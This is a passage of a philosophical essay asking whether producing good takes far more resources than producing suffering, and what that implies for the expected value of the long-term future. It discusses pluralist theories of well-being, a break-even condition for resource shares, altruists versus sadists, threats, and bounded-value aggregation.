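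On this theory the simplest evil needs only a very simple mind, as Chi's argument requires. But an animal with such a mind could also taste something it likes, which would be an equally simple good. If unsatisfied desire were the only bad, the simplest evil would need a more sophisticated mind than the simplest good, because a creature has to imagine something absent to want it in vain. A desire theorist therefore has little reason to think k is above 1, unless they think aversions weigh more than desires or they count only desires for complex things.

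Heathwood also denies that avoiding something you are averse to is a good. He dislikes feeling the tag of his shirt against his neck, but when he can't feel it, he is no better off than someone who doesn't mind shirt tags. If such avoidance were a good, a civilization could produce good with hardly any resources by creating minds that hate unicorns.

### Pain and pleasure of equal intensity

Pain might count for more than pleasure even if the two take the same resources to produce. Arguing for this requires comparing the intensity of a pleasure and a pain before deciding how much each is worth. Mathison defends the possibility of such comparisons with two points from Thomas Hurka's *Asymmetries in Value* (2010). People can tell that the pain of torture is more intense than the pleasure of eating a jelly bean, and pleasures and pains of similar intensity take up similar amounts of attention.

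Attention seems a reasonable answer to Knutsson's complaint that nobody knows what a unit of pleasure or pain is, at least for human beings. It works less well for hedonium and dolorium. A mind with only one feeling has nothing else to attend to, so even a faint pleasure might take up all its attention.

Mathison argues that pain is worse than an equally intense pleasure is good, and that human suffering reaches intensities that no human pleasure can match. Extra gin and tonics eventually stop adding pleasure, but each extra match held against the skin adds pain. He presents this limit on pleasure as a fact about humans and says that other beings might not have it, so Shulman could accept it and still expect pleasure and pain to be equally efficient.

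*Why Pain Matters More than Pleasure for Well-Being* proposes that pain has greater weight because it motivates people to pursue certain ends while also distracting them from those ends, and so partly defeats itself. Someone with a bad toothache wants to find a dentist but can't concentrate on finding one. If this is why pain matters more, the extra weight may not apply to dolorium, which would have no ends to pursue.

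### Lopsided lives

Simple and complex things can also be compared within a single life. Pummer (2017), in *Lopsided Lives*, considers a life with no pleasure and a great deal of pain that also contains vast amounts of knowledge, friendship and rationality. He finds it plausible that enough pain limits how good such a life can be, no matter how much of these goods it contains. The claim is even harder to deny if the person is in great pain at every moment.

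Hedonists can accept this easily, since they think that knowledge and friendship have no value in themselves. Pluralists have two main options, and Pummer thinks both are implausible.

One is a threshold. Suppose that a life with less than a certain amount of pain can be improved without limit, while a life with that amount or more can never score above 100. If two lives on either side of the threshold differ by a single pinprick, and each gains knowledge worth a million units, the life with less pain will score about a million and the other at most 100. It is hard to believe that a pinprick could matter so much.

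The other option is to limit how much the complex goods can add to any life. Pummer illustrates this with a limit of 1,000. Going from 5 units of these goods to 200 raises their contribution from 300 to 999, but going from 500 units to 20 million raises it by less than 0.01. Pummer thinks that if a difference of 195 units matters so much, a difference of nearly 20 million should matter more than that.

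He suggests that these problems may push philosophers back towards hedonism. That would be awkward for the argument from complexity, because its starting point, the power of pain to ruin a life, would then support a theory on which friendship isn't good in itself and k may well be 1. But pluralists could instead deny that enough pain always limits how good a life can be, or accept a limit on the complex goods as the lesser problem.

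Neither option directly limits the value of the best feasible future. That future need not contain any pain, and a limit within each life does not restrict the number of lives. With Pummer's figures, 200 units of complex goods contribute 999 to a single life, but 12,000 if a civilization divides them among forty lives with 5 units each. Running forty minds for an hour takes about as much energy as running one mind for forty hours. So a pluralist who accepts the limit might prefer many short lives with a little friendship in each, and would then get a lower k than someone who imagined a few long, rich lives.

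### Whether bliss limits how bad a life can be

The reverse of Pummer's constraint would be that enough pleasure limits how bad a painless life can be, whatever else goes wrong. A woman might feel bliss at every moment and never find out that nearly everything she believes is false, all her projects fail and her friends despise her. It is hard to believe that more false beliefs and failures could make her life as bad as decades of torture. If they couldn't, complex evils without suffering are not the worst things that can happen to anyone.

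A pluralist who accepts this constraint faces the same problem about thresholds and limits. They can avoid it by denying that false belief, failure and betrayal are robustly bad, since a painless life could then never fall below zero.

Many pluralists would probably set the two limits at different levels. They would say that constant agony makes a life bad overall, however much knowledge it contains, but not that constant bliss makes a life good overall, however deluded the person is. They might consider the blissful woman's life close to worthless. This is St. Jules's asymmetry applied to whole lives, and it gives these pluralists good reason to think simple evils can be extreme even though simple goods can't. A hedonist would reject the asymmetry, and so would a pluralist who thinks the woman is doing very well.

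### What complex evils do to the cost ratio

In the earlier example with invented numbers, an hour of agony took 1 joule and an hour of a rich life took 150. Suppose an hour of a complex evil, such as a life of enmity and betrayal, also takes 150 joules. The table leaves out hedonium and measures everything against an hour of agony.

| Badness of an hour of complex evil | Goodness of an hour of rich life | Most efficient evil | k |
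|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Agony | 150 |
| 2 | 1 | Agony | 150 |
| 2 | 2 | Agony | 75 |
| 1,000 | 1 | Complex evil | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Complex evil | 1 |

These figures assume that agony, betrayal and friendship all fall on one scale. Van der Deijl (2025), in *Well-being, Ill-being, and everything in between*, argues that theories with a single good have a clear advantage in explaining degrees of well-being, because pluralists must combine different goods into one quantity. Pluralists may not be able to give such definite numbers, but they can still ask which row is closest to what they believe.

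If nothing is worse than agony, k stays at 150. This seems the most likely case if Bradford's preferred view of failure is right, or if most of what is bad about betrayal is the distress it causes. If the complex evil is twice as bad as agony, it is the worst thing that can happen in an hour, but it still takes 150 times as much energy as agony. A civilization that wanted to do harm would therefore choose agony, and k would fall only if the rich life were also worth more than before.

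If the complex evil is a thousand times as bad as agony, k depends on whether the best goods are equally strong. On calebp's picture they are, so k is 1 and the argument from complexity fails. If only the evils are that strong, k is 1,000 and the argument is stronger than Chi supposed. Hedonium could still lower this figure. For a pluralist who thinks a joule of bliss is a tenth as good as a joule of agony is bad, k is at most 10 if agony is the most efficient evil, and at most about 67 if the complex evil is available.

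With these numbers, k reaches 1 only if an hour of the complex evil is at least 150 times as bad as an hour of agony, and the rich life is good to the same degree. The evil could include agony, as when someone is tortured by a person they love, but the betrayal and despair would have to make the experience at least 150 times as bad as the pain alone. That is hard to believe if a small fragment of a mind can suffer as much as a person can.

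The objection from calebp is much easier to believe if agony needs a whole mind. An hour of agony would then take 100 joules, and the complex evil would be more efficient if it were more than one and a half times as bad. The objection should therefore appeal most to people who already doubt that a fragment of a mind can be in agony. For them k was only 1.5, and it falls to 1 if complex evils and complex goods are both twice as strong as agony.

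## From 2013 to 2026: the reply that those who want good will control more resources

Someone can accept that good takes far more energy to produce than suffering and still expect the future to be good. Many people want others to be happy, and hardly anyone wants others to suffer for its own sake. If future people use resources for what they want, they would probably use far more on good than on suffering, perhaps enough to make up for the difference in energy required.

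The reply is that more people want good than want suffering, and that those who want good will control a large share of resources because they are patient, because they cooperate, or because the very rich run out of selfish things to buy. The second claim does not follow from the first, since altruists could outnumber sadists a thousand to one and still control almost nothing.

### How much more people would have to spend on good

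The accounting identity answers this. A future is better than an empty universe when the share of resources spent on good, multiplied by the efficiency of good, exceeds the share spent on suffering, multiplied by the efficiency of suffering. Since k is the efficiency of suffering divided by the efficiency of good, this happens when

share spent on good ÷ share spent on suffering > k

Whether the net value is positive or negative doesn't depend on the total amount of resources or on the share that people spend on things that are neither good nor bad.

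Suppose a civilization has 1,000 joules and spends 90% on good, 1% on suffering and the rest on upkeep. Each joule spent on suffering produces 2 units of it, for a total of 20 units. Only the amount of good depends on k.

| k | Good per joule | Total good | Total bad | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 180 | 20 | 160 |
| 90 | 0.022 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 18 | 20 | −2 |

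At k = 100, the future is slightly worse than nothing, even though people devoted ninety times as many resources to good as to suffering. If k were 150, as in the earlier example where a hundredth of a mind could be in agony, a civilization that devoted 1% of its resources to suffering could not offset it, because it would have to devote 150% of its resources to good. But if a pluralist values hedonium highly enough that k is only 10, devoting a little over 10% to good would outweigh that 1%.

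The condition also applies to an uncertain future, as long as the shares are averages over the possible futures, weighted by probability. A 1% chance that somebody turns everything into dolorium adds one percentage point to the expected share of suffering.

### Lazy rather than evil

In *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, Ben West (2017) describes a 2014 lunch with a fellow effective altruist who changed West's mind about the future. West had expected it to be bad because of factory farming. American farms killed about ten billion land animals a year, and new technology had made the animals' lives worse. For example, once farmers could give chickens synthetic vitamins, they no longer had to let the birds outdoors.

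His companion replied that people want cheap food that tastes good and don't want chickens to suffer, but for now the easiest way to produce that food causes suffering. When people find an easier way, the suffering stops, as it did for the mules that trucks replaced. Meat grown without an animal could end it for chickens, and robots that feel nothing could replace enslaved workers on cocoa farms. West adds that some shoppers pay extra for slave-free chocolate, but he knows of no large group that pays extra for cruelty.

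This is good evidence about motives, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one West drew. When a reader asked why a future with less suffering would be a good one, West explained that he had assumed steady improvement would eventually bring the total above zero. Another reader pointed out that a technology that avoids suffering by avoiding consciousness also avoids happiness. A farm run by unfeeling robots adds nothing to either side of the break-even condition, so someone still has to spend resources on producing good.

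Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), explain why they expect people to do so. They compare what future people will want for others with what we would want after careful reflection. The two sets of preferences might be parallel, with both favouring the same things; anti-parallel, with future people valuing exactly what we think bad; or orthogonal, with future people caring about things that leave us indifferent. A mind could care about vastly many things, so one that does not share our values is much more likely to be indifferent to them than to want their exact opposite. For example, an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would have no particular aversion to happy lives.

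Their evidence about people today supports the same conclusion. Societies have rules against hurting others but not against helping them, and most people would prefer humans and animals to be happy if they had to give up nothing for it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect future people to make many more minds to create happiness than to create suffering. They think these minds will largely determine the value of the future, because a mind designed to feel could produce orders of magnitude more happiness or suffering per joule than a mind designed to work. The human brain uses only about a fifth of the body's energy, and only a small part of that goes into the most intense experiences.

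MacAskill made much the same argument in chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He wrote that people sometimes make good things just because they are good, but rarely make bad things just because they are bad. He thought the worst future would be more bad than the best would be good, but he still expected the future to be good on balance because the best seemed much more likely. In effect, he accepted that k is above 1 and judged that the difference between the resources put toward good and bad things is larger.

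The size of the difference is still a guess. In a footnote, Brauner and Grosse-Holz suppose that future people will spend forty times as much on altruistic aims as on aims opposed to them, and call the numbers there "wild guesses". With a ratio of 40, the expected value of deliberate spending is positive for a hedonist whose k is 1 and for a pluralist whose k is 10, but negative for anyone whose k is 150. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that the future looks bad only on views that focus fairly strongly on preventing bad things. But a pluralist with a k of 150 also gets a negative result, even if they think pain and pleasure of equal intensity matter equally.

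### Relieving suffering that already exists

The figure of 40 is a guess used in a calculation about cosmic rescue, the possibility that our descendants could help suffering beings elsewhere in the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume a 20% chance that such beings exist, and that altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources on relieving suffering. In expectation, this comes to about 5% of the combined spending of altruists and anti-altruists, while anti-altruists spend 2.5% of it creating suffering. So even someone who cares only about suffering could welcome human expansion, since people would relieve twice as much as they deliberately caused. The result depends heavily on the guess, and reverses if the ratio of altruistic to anti-altruistic spending is below 20 to 1.

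The calculation assumes that relieving a unit of suffering takes the same resources as creating one. If so, the cost ratio doesn't put altruists at a disadvantage while there is suffering left to relieve, because relieving it yields as much value per joule as dolorium destroys. They would fall behind only after the existing suffering ran out and they had to create goods such as friendship and knowledge, which take more resources to produce.

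### Whether patient altruists will win

Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* (2013) argues against the view that competition will eliminate altruism over time because those who spend resources on others have less to spend on getting ahead. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to survive and gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. Competition between such planners would favour patience rather than selfishness, because patient investors save more and end up richer, and people who care about the next century may have more children in order to influence it.

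History doesn't look like this, and Christiano offers two explanations. Animals mostly follow short-term drives and don't plan for distant goals. Humans can't pass on their values reliably. Children form their own, and a charitable foundation has to hire new staff, whose views slowly move it back towards what most people think. He expected both obstacles to weaken if people could build machines with chosen values. A reader doubted that anyone would build such machines in time, or that they could compete with less careful designs. Christiano granted that values might change in important ways during the transition. He put the chance of handling it successfully between 50% and 90%.

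If Christiano is right, altruists will control much more than they do now, but this doesn't help with the break-even condition, which depends on the ratio of altruists' resources to sadists'. Suppose patient altruists have 5% of all resources, patient sadists have 0.05%, and impatient people have the rest. If the patient groups double their resources relative to everyone else in each generation, then after ten generations altruists have about 97% and sadists about 1%, so altruists still have a hundred times as much as sadists. Patience therefore makes a slightly good future very good if k is 50, but makes a slightly bad future very bad if k is 200. Anyone who cites patience as a reason for optimism has to show that sadists are even rarer among patient people than among impatient people.

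Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, questions whether altruists would outcompete other patient groups. He models each group's share of the population with an equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a group's share grows if its values spread faster than average. When patient altruists compete only with impatient people, and the altruists' values spread 50% faster, the altruists grow from 1% of the population to about 60% in ten steps. Crawford then adds fanatics, such as religious or political extremists, who start at 0.2% of the population and whose values spread 20% faster than the altruists'. The altruists rise to just over 20% and then decline, while the fanatics keep growing.

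Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than others forever. But he doubts that altruists will either, since movements such as Nazism have spread very quickly in times of fear. Altruists may also be more reluctant to take drastic steps, because they worry about the consequences and whether their own values are right, but they may understand the world better and find it easier to cooperate. He concludes that we should be deeply uncertain. Most fanatics don't want suffering for its own sake, which matters for the cost ratio. But a world they controlled might contain very little of what anyone else thinks good, which would still reduce the numerator of the break-even condition.

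Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that Tomasik accepts Christiano's reasoning in principle but doubts that altruists with very long horizons would beat corporations and governments that plan over the medium term. He also points out that humane values have only mild control over the world now, so it would be surprising if they had much more in the distant future. Altruists are also not always patient, and *The Future Might Not Be So Great* raises the possibility that they will spend their money on people alive today and leave the future to others.

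### Wealth that pursues neither aim

Altruists might gain influence without being patient if everyone becomes rich enough. A person can eat only so much, but there is no obvious limit to how many people they can help. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote for Forethought's *Better Futures* series, considers the argument that people millions of times richer than us would satisfy their selfish wants and spend nearly all their remaining wealth on altruism, even if they cared about it only slightly.

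Billionaires' current giving is weak evidence against this reply. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn around $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Selfish wants may have no limit either. Someone might want galaxies as collector's items, thousands of blissful copies of themselves, or more monuments than a rival has. Forethought concludes that the share of resources spent on altruism will probably rise, but is not very confident that it will become the largest share.

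The future can still be good if most wealth goes to monuments and empty galaxies. Christiano suspected that altruists would create most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1% of it. Selfish people have little reason to create as many new people as they could, or to make sure those people enjoy being alive. But when altruists control so little, a small amount of suffering can cancel the good they do. If 1% of resources goes to good and k is 100, the future is better than nothing only if less than 0.01% goes to suffering, including any suffering the monument builders cause.

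### Harm for other reasons

People cause a great deal of suffering while pursuing other goals. Anthis lists "Value Through Intent" and "Disvalue Through Intent" separately in the table of considerations, and gives reasons why an advanced civilization might make others suffer. These include labour, war games, scientific experiments, revenge, punishment, religion, threats and sadism. Anthis treats factory farming as evidence on both sides. It suggests that human intentions matter less than optimists think, since nobody set out to make chickens miserable. But it is also in some sense intentional, because people could end it and choose not to.

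Suffering that is only a by-product should be produced much less efficiently than dolorium, because nobody is trying to increase it. Suppose a civilization spends 30% of its resources on digital workers who suffer a thousandth as much per joule as dolorium. That does as much harm as spending 0.03% on dolorium. If the workers suffered a tenth as much per joule as dolorium, the harm would equal spending 3% on dolorium, and the civilization could not break even at a k of 30 however it spent the rest. The reply therefore depends on by-products causing little suffering per joule, as well as on people having good intentions.

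Revenge, punishment and religious torture are different, because the people responsible want the suffering to be severe. One of West's readers cited religious torture as a historical example of sadism, and West answered that a desire for power seems a better explanation. He may be right about the motive, but a ruler who builds a hell for heretics to stay in power will still try to make it as terrible as possible. The break-even condition depends on how many people would put effort into producing suffering, whatever their reasons, and this is a larger group than those who like suffering for its own sake.

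Even so, nobody knows how these considerations add up. Anthis scored each entry and combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. As Anthis stresses, the scores are one person's judgments. The categories also overlap. Still, the scores show that someone can take the argument from good intentions seriously and expect a future whose net value is near zero or negative.

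### Malevolent leaders

An average over people can be misleading if a few of them have most of the power. In a 2020 essay on long-term risks from malevolent actors, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann wrote about people with strong psychopathic, narcissistic, Machiavellian or sadistic traits. Such people are rare, but they may be unusually keen to gain power and unusually ruthless in seeking it. Hitler, Stalin and Mao were among their examples.

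Suppose people in the future will probably spend 60% of their resources on good and 0.1% on suffering, a ratio of 600, but there is a 2% chance that a sadist gains permanent control of everything and spends all of it on suffering. The 2% chance lowers the expected share spent on good only slightly, to 58.8%, but raises the expected share spent on suffering from 0.1% to about 2.1%. The ratio falls to 28, and almost all the expected suffering comes from the future the sadist controls.

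This example assumes a ruler with no other interests. Tyrants of the past spent far more on armies and industry than on cruelty. If the sadist spent only 1% on suffering and nothing on good, the ratio would stay at about 500. So for most values of k that pluralists are likely to have, a cruel dictator threatens the value of the future only if he devotes a large share of it to cruelty. Nobody has yet had the power to do that, so history offers little evidence of how many would.

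### Disagreement about what is good

The 90% in the first example has to be spent on things that the person judging considers good, and people who all want to do good may want very different things. Forethought doubts that future people will come to agree on what is good, even with superintelligent advisers. If there are objective moral truths, people might discover them but find them alien and ignore them, or might prefer not to find out. If there are none, it is hard to see why reflection should lead people with different starting points to the same view.

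People seem to agree more now than they will later, because theories of well-being that recommend similar lives today would recommend very different ones to people who could design minds. Forethought compares this to two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions, and are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Even two classical utilitarians would want the same future only if they agreed on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

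This is a particular problem for pluralists. Suppose altruists spend 90% of resources on what they consider good, and half of that goes to hedonium. A pluralist who thinks hedonium is worthless will count only 45% as spent on good, so the break-even k falls from 90 to 45. Christiano estimated that a future shaped by humanity's long-term preferences would be worse than one shaped by his own values by a factor of perhaps 10, and probably not 1,000. A factor of 10 would reduce the break-even k from 90 to 9.

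Suffering doesn't become less bad in this way when different people produce it, because nearly everyone agrees that agony is bad, whoever causes it and whatever that person believes. So the more complex someone thinks the good is, the higher their k is likely to be and the less of other people's spending they will count as good. Both effects make the reply from motives less convincing to the people whom the argument from complexity addresses.

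### Trade between people with different values

Disagreement would matter less if people could trade. Forethought imagines a majority who want an ordinary kind of utopia and a minority of utilitarians who want as much well-being as possible. If the majority gets the Milky Way and the minority gets every other reachable galaxy, each group has a future it considers close to the best. People could also make things that several groups value. Hedonists want bliss and some pluralists mainly want wisdom, so both might be satisfied with a society whose members are very blissful and very wise.

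Trades like the division of galaxies work because one side is easy to satisfy. When both sides want as much as possible and disagree about what to make, neither gains much from a deal. Forethought thinks that having similar values can even make a deal harder. Two people who care about worship but disagree about which god to worship have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Forethought guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people who want resources without limit as among people in general. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, altruists might then make up about 1% of those competing for distant galaxies.

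A high k makes some trades more attractive. Suppose a company runs digital workers whose suffering does as much harm as 5 joules of dolorium, and workers who don't suffer would use 10 joules more. An altruist with a k of 1 should refuse to provide the extra energy, because that would mean giving up 10 joules' worth of good to prevent harm equal to 5. If k is 100, preventing the harm is worth as much as 500 joules spent on good, so the altruist should gladly provide the 10 joules. People who think good takes a lot of resources to produce therefore have strong reasons to offer resources in exchange for less suffering to those who cause it carelessly, who have little reason to refuse.

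Such arguments made MacAskill somewhat more optimistic. In *What We Owe the Future* he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to about 10%, then settled on 5% to 10%. That estimate is still positive, so he evidently doesn't expect suffering to cancel out the good.

### Threats

Paying people to stop causing suffering gives others a reason to start. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about animal mistreatment and Alice doesn't care at all. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she would use for something he thinks is worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

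Even if few people want suffering for its own sake, that offers no protection against Alice, who doesn't want anything to suffer but does want something that Bob has.

If suffering takes few resources to produce, Alice's threats are more powerful. Preventing a joule from being spent on dolorium is worth as much to Bob as k joules spent on good. If k is 1 and Alice threatens to spend 10 joules on dolorium, Bob should never give up more than 10 joules to stop her. If k is 90, he might give up as many as 900. Someone who controlled 1% of all resources could then demand everything from an altruist who controlled 90%. At those same shares, the value of the good and the suffering in the future would balance.

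Suppose Alice has 1% of resources, Bob has 90% and k is 30. If Bob refuses and she carries out her threat, her dolorium cancels a third of the good he can do. If he instead gives her as much as it is worth to him to prevent this, he loses just as much, a third of his resources, but nobody suffers. So a high k can greatly reduce the value of the future even if everyone always gives in and no one ever makes dolorium.

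Alice would gain nothing from threatening someone who never gives in. Anthis suggests that people could prevent threats by committing themselves in advance, or through norms against interfering with one another. Baumann proposes that agents adopt "surrogate goals", meaning that they care strongly about preventing something harmless so that anyone making threats will target that instead. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect threats to use few resources because uncooperative behaviour is bad for everyone. Their argument seems a good reason to expect few threats when k is near 1, since Alice can't demand much more than she risks. When k is 90, she can risk 10 joules in the hope of gaining 900, so she might keep making threats even if most of her victims refuse.

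Forethought finds it unclear whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or whether it would last. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so tend to lose resources to people with fewer scruples. Forethought says it hasn't looked into the problem closely, and that little has been published on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. It still recommends trying hard to prevent threats that destroy value, even if this requires some sacrifice. For someone who believes that good takes far more resources to produce than suffering, the reply from motives can succeed only if such threats are prevented.

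## Futures with both goods and suffering: how much a small share of suffering counts

The break-even condition assumes that resources aimed at good produce it at full efficiency, and that doubling the resources doubles the good or harm. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, August 2025) concludes that few of the futures humanity might reach would be "mostly great", meaning at least half as valuable as the best feasible future. It describes one model in which people who aim at good mostly miss it, and another in which value has an upper limit. Both models change how much harm a small amount of suffering does to an otherwise good future, though neither is about the resources needed to produce complex goods.

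### Good as a product of factors

In the first model, the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Yudkowsky's examples seemed to require multiplying values in this way.

Forethought illustrates this by drawing each factor at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The average factor is 0.5 however many there are, but the average value of the future halves with each factor added, so with five factors it is 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03. The future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, which is only about 7% of the 0.48 at the 99.9th percentile, used here as the best feasible future. Only about one future in sixty is mostly great. One low factor can remove most of the value. If six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78 but their product is 0.021.

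Forethought doesn't apply the model to suffering. But someone who accepts the argument from complexity might think that the good needs all five factors and agony needs only one. In that case, people who aim at good and score 0.8 on every factor get 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about a third, of the value their resources could have produced. People who aim at suffering and score 0.8 on their one factor get 80% of the harm. This gives suffering an advantage of about 2.4 times on top of the cost ratio, or 16 times if everyone scores 0.5. A civilization that spends 90% of its resources on good and 1% on suffering would break even at a k of 90 without these losses, but at a k of about 5.6 if everyone scores 0.5.

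This problem is separate from how many resources it takes to produce complex goods. A way to make friendship with fewer resources would lower k, but it wouldn't help a civilization that had put its resources into something slightly different from what is good.

There are several reasons to doubt that the extra advantage is this large. For hedonists, pleasure may require no more factors than pain, so the problem mostly affects pluralists. Forethought also thinks that the worst experiences are far worse than most other bad ones, which suggests that careless torturers would often fall well short of the worst suffering too. The factors may also not be independent, since a civilization wise enough to treat digital minds well is probably more likely to get other things right. If one random draw set all five factors at once, the average value would be 1/6 instead of 1/32.

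The evidence for multiplying is also weak. Forethought points out that wealth is distributed roughly as if it were the product of many causes, but people mostly want wealth as a means to other things. A better analogy is someone whose life goes well except for chronic pain or severe depression, and whose well-being may be closer to that of an ordinary life than to the best lives. This judgment seems right, but it shows how much a bad thing can take away from a life, and a model without negative values can't fully represent that.

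*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a review of the essay series, calls the model's lack of negative values a major mistake, because humanity could easily produce a future worse than nothing, for example by spreading suffering wildlife across the universe. This is a good objection for mixed futures, since the model can represent the absence of a good but not something actively bad. One fix is to multiply the factors only for the good and subtract suffering separately, as in the calculation with 90% and 1%.

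The review also suggests that if there were hundreds of factors, the average future might have only 10<sup>−20</sup> of the value of a near-best one, which would make improving the future astronomically more important than surviving. Shulman drew nearly the opposite lesson in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of the essay (Moorhouse posts as finm). He argued that if the good is that fragile, people will still get many factors wrong after any improvement, and going from 10<sup>−10</sup> to 10<sup>−9</sup> of the best is a tiny gain. He thinks it is far more valuable to protect a future that would otherwise get everything right. MacAskill agreed that this holds for a hundred factors, but thought it might not hold for five.

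Someone who stops a joule from going to dolorium prevents all the harm it would have done, even if the civilization gets every part of the good wrong, so Shulman's problem doesn't apply to preventing suffering. The more factors a pluralist thinks the good has, the more reason they therefore have to work on preventing suffering, as long as large amounts of suffering are reasonably likely.

### When value grows with resources

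If value grows in proportion to resources, as total utilitarians think, the simple accounting holds, and a small share of suffering usually reduces total value only slightly. If a civilization devotes 99% of its resources to the most efficient good and 1% to suffering, it gets 98% of the best feasible value when k is 1 and 89% when k is 10. When k is 150, as before, the suffering outweighs all the good.

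Forethought thinks that mostly-great futures are rare on these views for a different reason. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best future. Most uses of those galaxies would also be far less efficient than the best use, even if everyone living there were happy and free.

These views can seem fanatical. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, with very little suffering. This society occupies only one solar system, so someone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources would have to prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. To avoid this conclusion, some people hold that value has an upper limit.

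### Two ways to combine goods and bads under a ceiling

Suppose *x* star systems full of good are worth *x* ÷ (1 + *x*). One system is worth 0.5, ten are worth 0.91, and the 10<sup>22</sup> stars that humanity could reach are worth almost exactly 1. Common-sense utopia then already has half the maximum possible value. Suppose also that bads follow the same curve below zero, so that one system full of suffering is worth −0.5 when k is 1.

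The value of a mixed future depends on when the curve is applied. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the curve, while separate aggregation applies the curve to each and then subtracts. Suppose a civilization fills all 10<sup>22</sup> star systems with good except for one, which it fills with suffering. With joint aggregation, the difference is still about 10<sup>22</sup>, so the future is worth almost exactly 1. With separate aggregation, the goods are worth almost 1 and the bads −0.5, so the future is worth just under 0.5 and is no longer mostly great.

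A higher cost ratio makes even smaller shares matter. If k is 10, a tenth of a star system can produce as much suffering as a whole one does when k is 1. The table gives the largest share of resources that could go to suffering in an otherwise ideal future that would still be mostly great.

| How value adds up | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to resources | 25% | 4.5% | 0.33% |
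| Ceiling, joint aggregation | 50% | 9% | 0.66% |
| Ceiling and matching floor, separate aggregation | 10<sup>−22</sup> | 10<sup>−23</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>−25</sup> |
| Ceiling but no floor, separate aggregation | 5 × 10<sup>−23</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−24</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>−25</sup> |

If we aggregate goods and suffering separately, even a k of 1 leaves almost no room for suffering, so the method of aggregation matters far more than the cost ratio.

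A ceiling on value with a matching floor also undermines the argument from complexity as a claim about how far the best and worst futures are from zero. A civilization with 10<sup>22</sup> stars could get very close to both limits, so the best future would be worth about 1 and the worst about −1, whether k was 1 or 150. The break-even condition still holds, because goods and bads follow the same curve, so the future is better than nothing whenever there is more good than bad. If there is a ceiling but no floor, the worst future is about k × 10<sup>22</sup> times as far from zero as the best. Anyone who holds that view already has an overwhelming reason to care about the worst futures, and the energy that friendship takes adds little to that reason.

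These tiny shares depend on how low the ceiling is. If it took a galaxy of good to get halfway to the ceiling, a civilization could devote one part in 20 billion of its resources to suffering at a k of 1. Forethought replies that as the ceiling rises, the view becomes more like one on which value grows in proportion to resources, and the common-sense utopia again looks almost worthless.

### Objections to the ceilings

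A ceiling on value would most naturally apply to the whole universe, but the universe is probably so large that humanity could add very little to its value. If a million star systems elsewhere were already full of good, one more would add about 10<sup>−12</sup> and two more would add twice that. The curve is almost straight over such a short stretch, so value would in practice grow in proportion to the resources humanity used.

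To affect decisions, the ceiling must apply to the difference humanity makes. Forethought objects that such a view can rank one option above another that has better prospects for the universe as a whole. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to contain 0 or 10 units of good. Option A adds 5 units either way, for a total of 5 or 15. Option B adds 16 units if the rest contains 0 and removes 4 if it contains 10, for a total of 16 or 6. B has better prospects, since its higher and lower totals are each 1 unit above A's. But someone who applies the curve to humanity's contribution gets 0.83 for A and an average of 0.07 for B, and prefers A.

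Joint aggregation has another problem, which Forethought calls scale tipping. If a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel out some happy galaxies, the future is worth 0. Adding a common-sense utopia around a single star raises the future's value to 0.5, which makes it mostly great. It is hard to believe that one star could matter so much when so many beings are suffering.

In the comments on the summary, a reader, OscarD, proposed a view that avoids this. It multiplies the average welfare of everyone who exists by a number that grows more and more slowly as the population increases. One happy star hardly changes the average across millions of galaxies, so it can't decide the overall value. MacAskill agreed, and noted that the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view. But he pointed out that this view, too, has to be limited to the difference humanity makes, and that it would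 probably make near-term extinction look very good.

A floor on how bad a future can be causes problems whether good and suffering are aggregated separately or jointly. Suppose a future contains 1,000 star systems of suffering and no good, with a value of −0.999. With separate aggregation, adding a billion more systems of suffering would lower the value by less than 0.001, while adding a hundredth of a system of good would raise it by about 0.01, so the two changes together would count as an improvement. With joint aggregation, someone who held this view would have to accept a coin flip between a vast increase in suffering and just enough good to cancel out the existing suffering.

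Without a floor on value, joint aggregation tends to favour extinction. If the best future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10<sup>22</sup>, a one in 10<sup>22</sup> chance of the worst cancels out a near-certainty of the best. Forethought considers separate aggregation without a floor perhaps the least implausible bounded view, but on that view even a tiny amount of suffering would outweigh any utopia.

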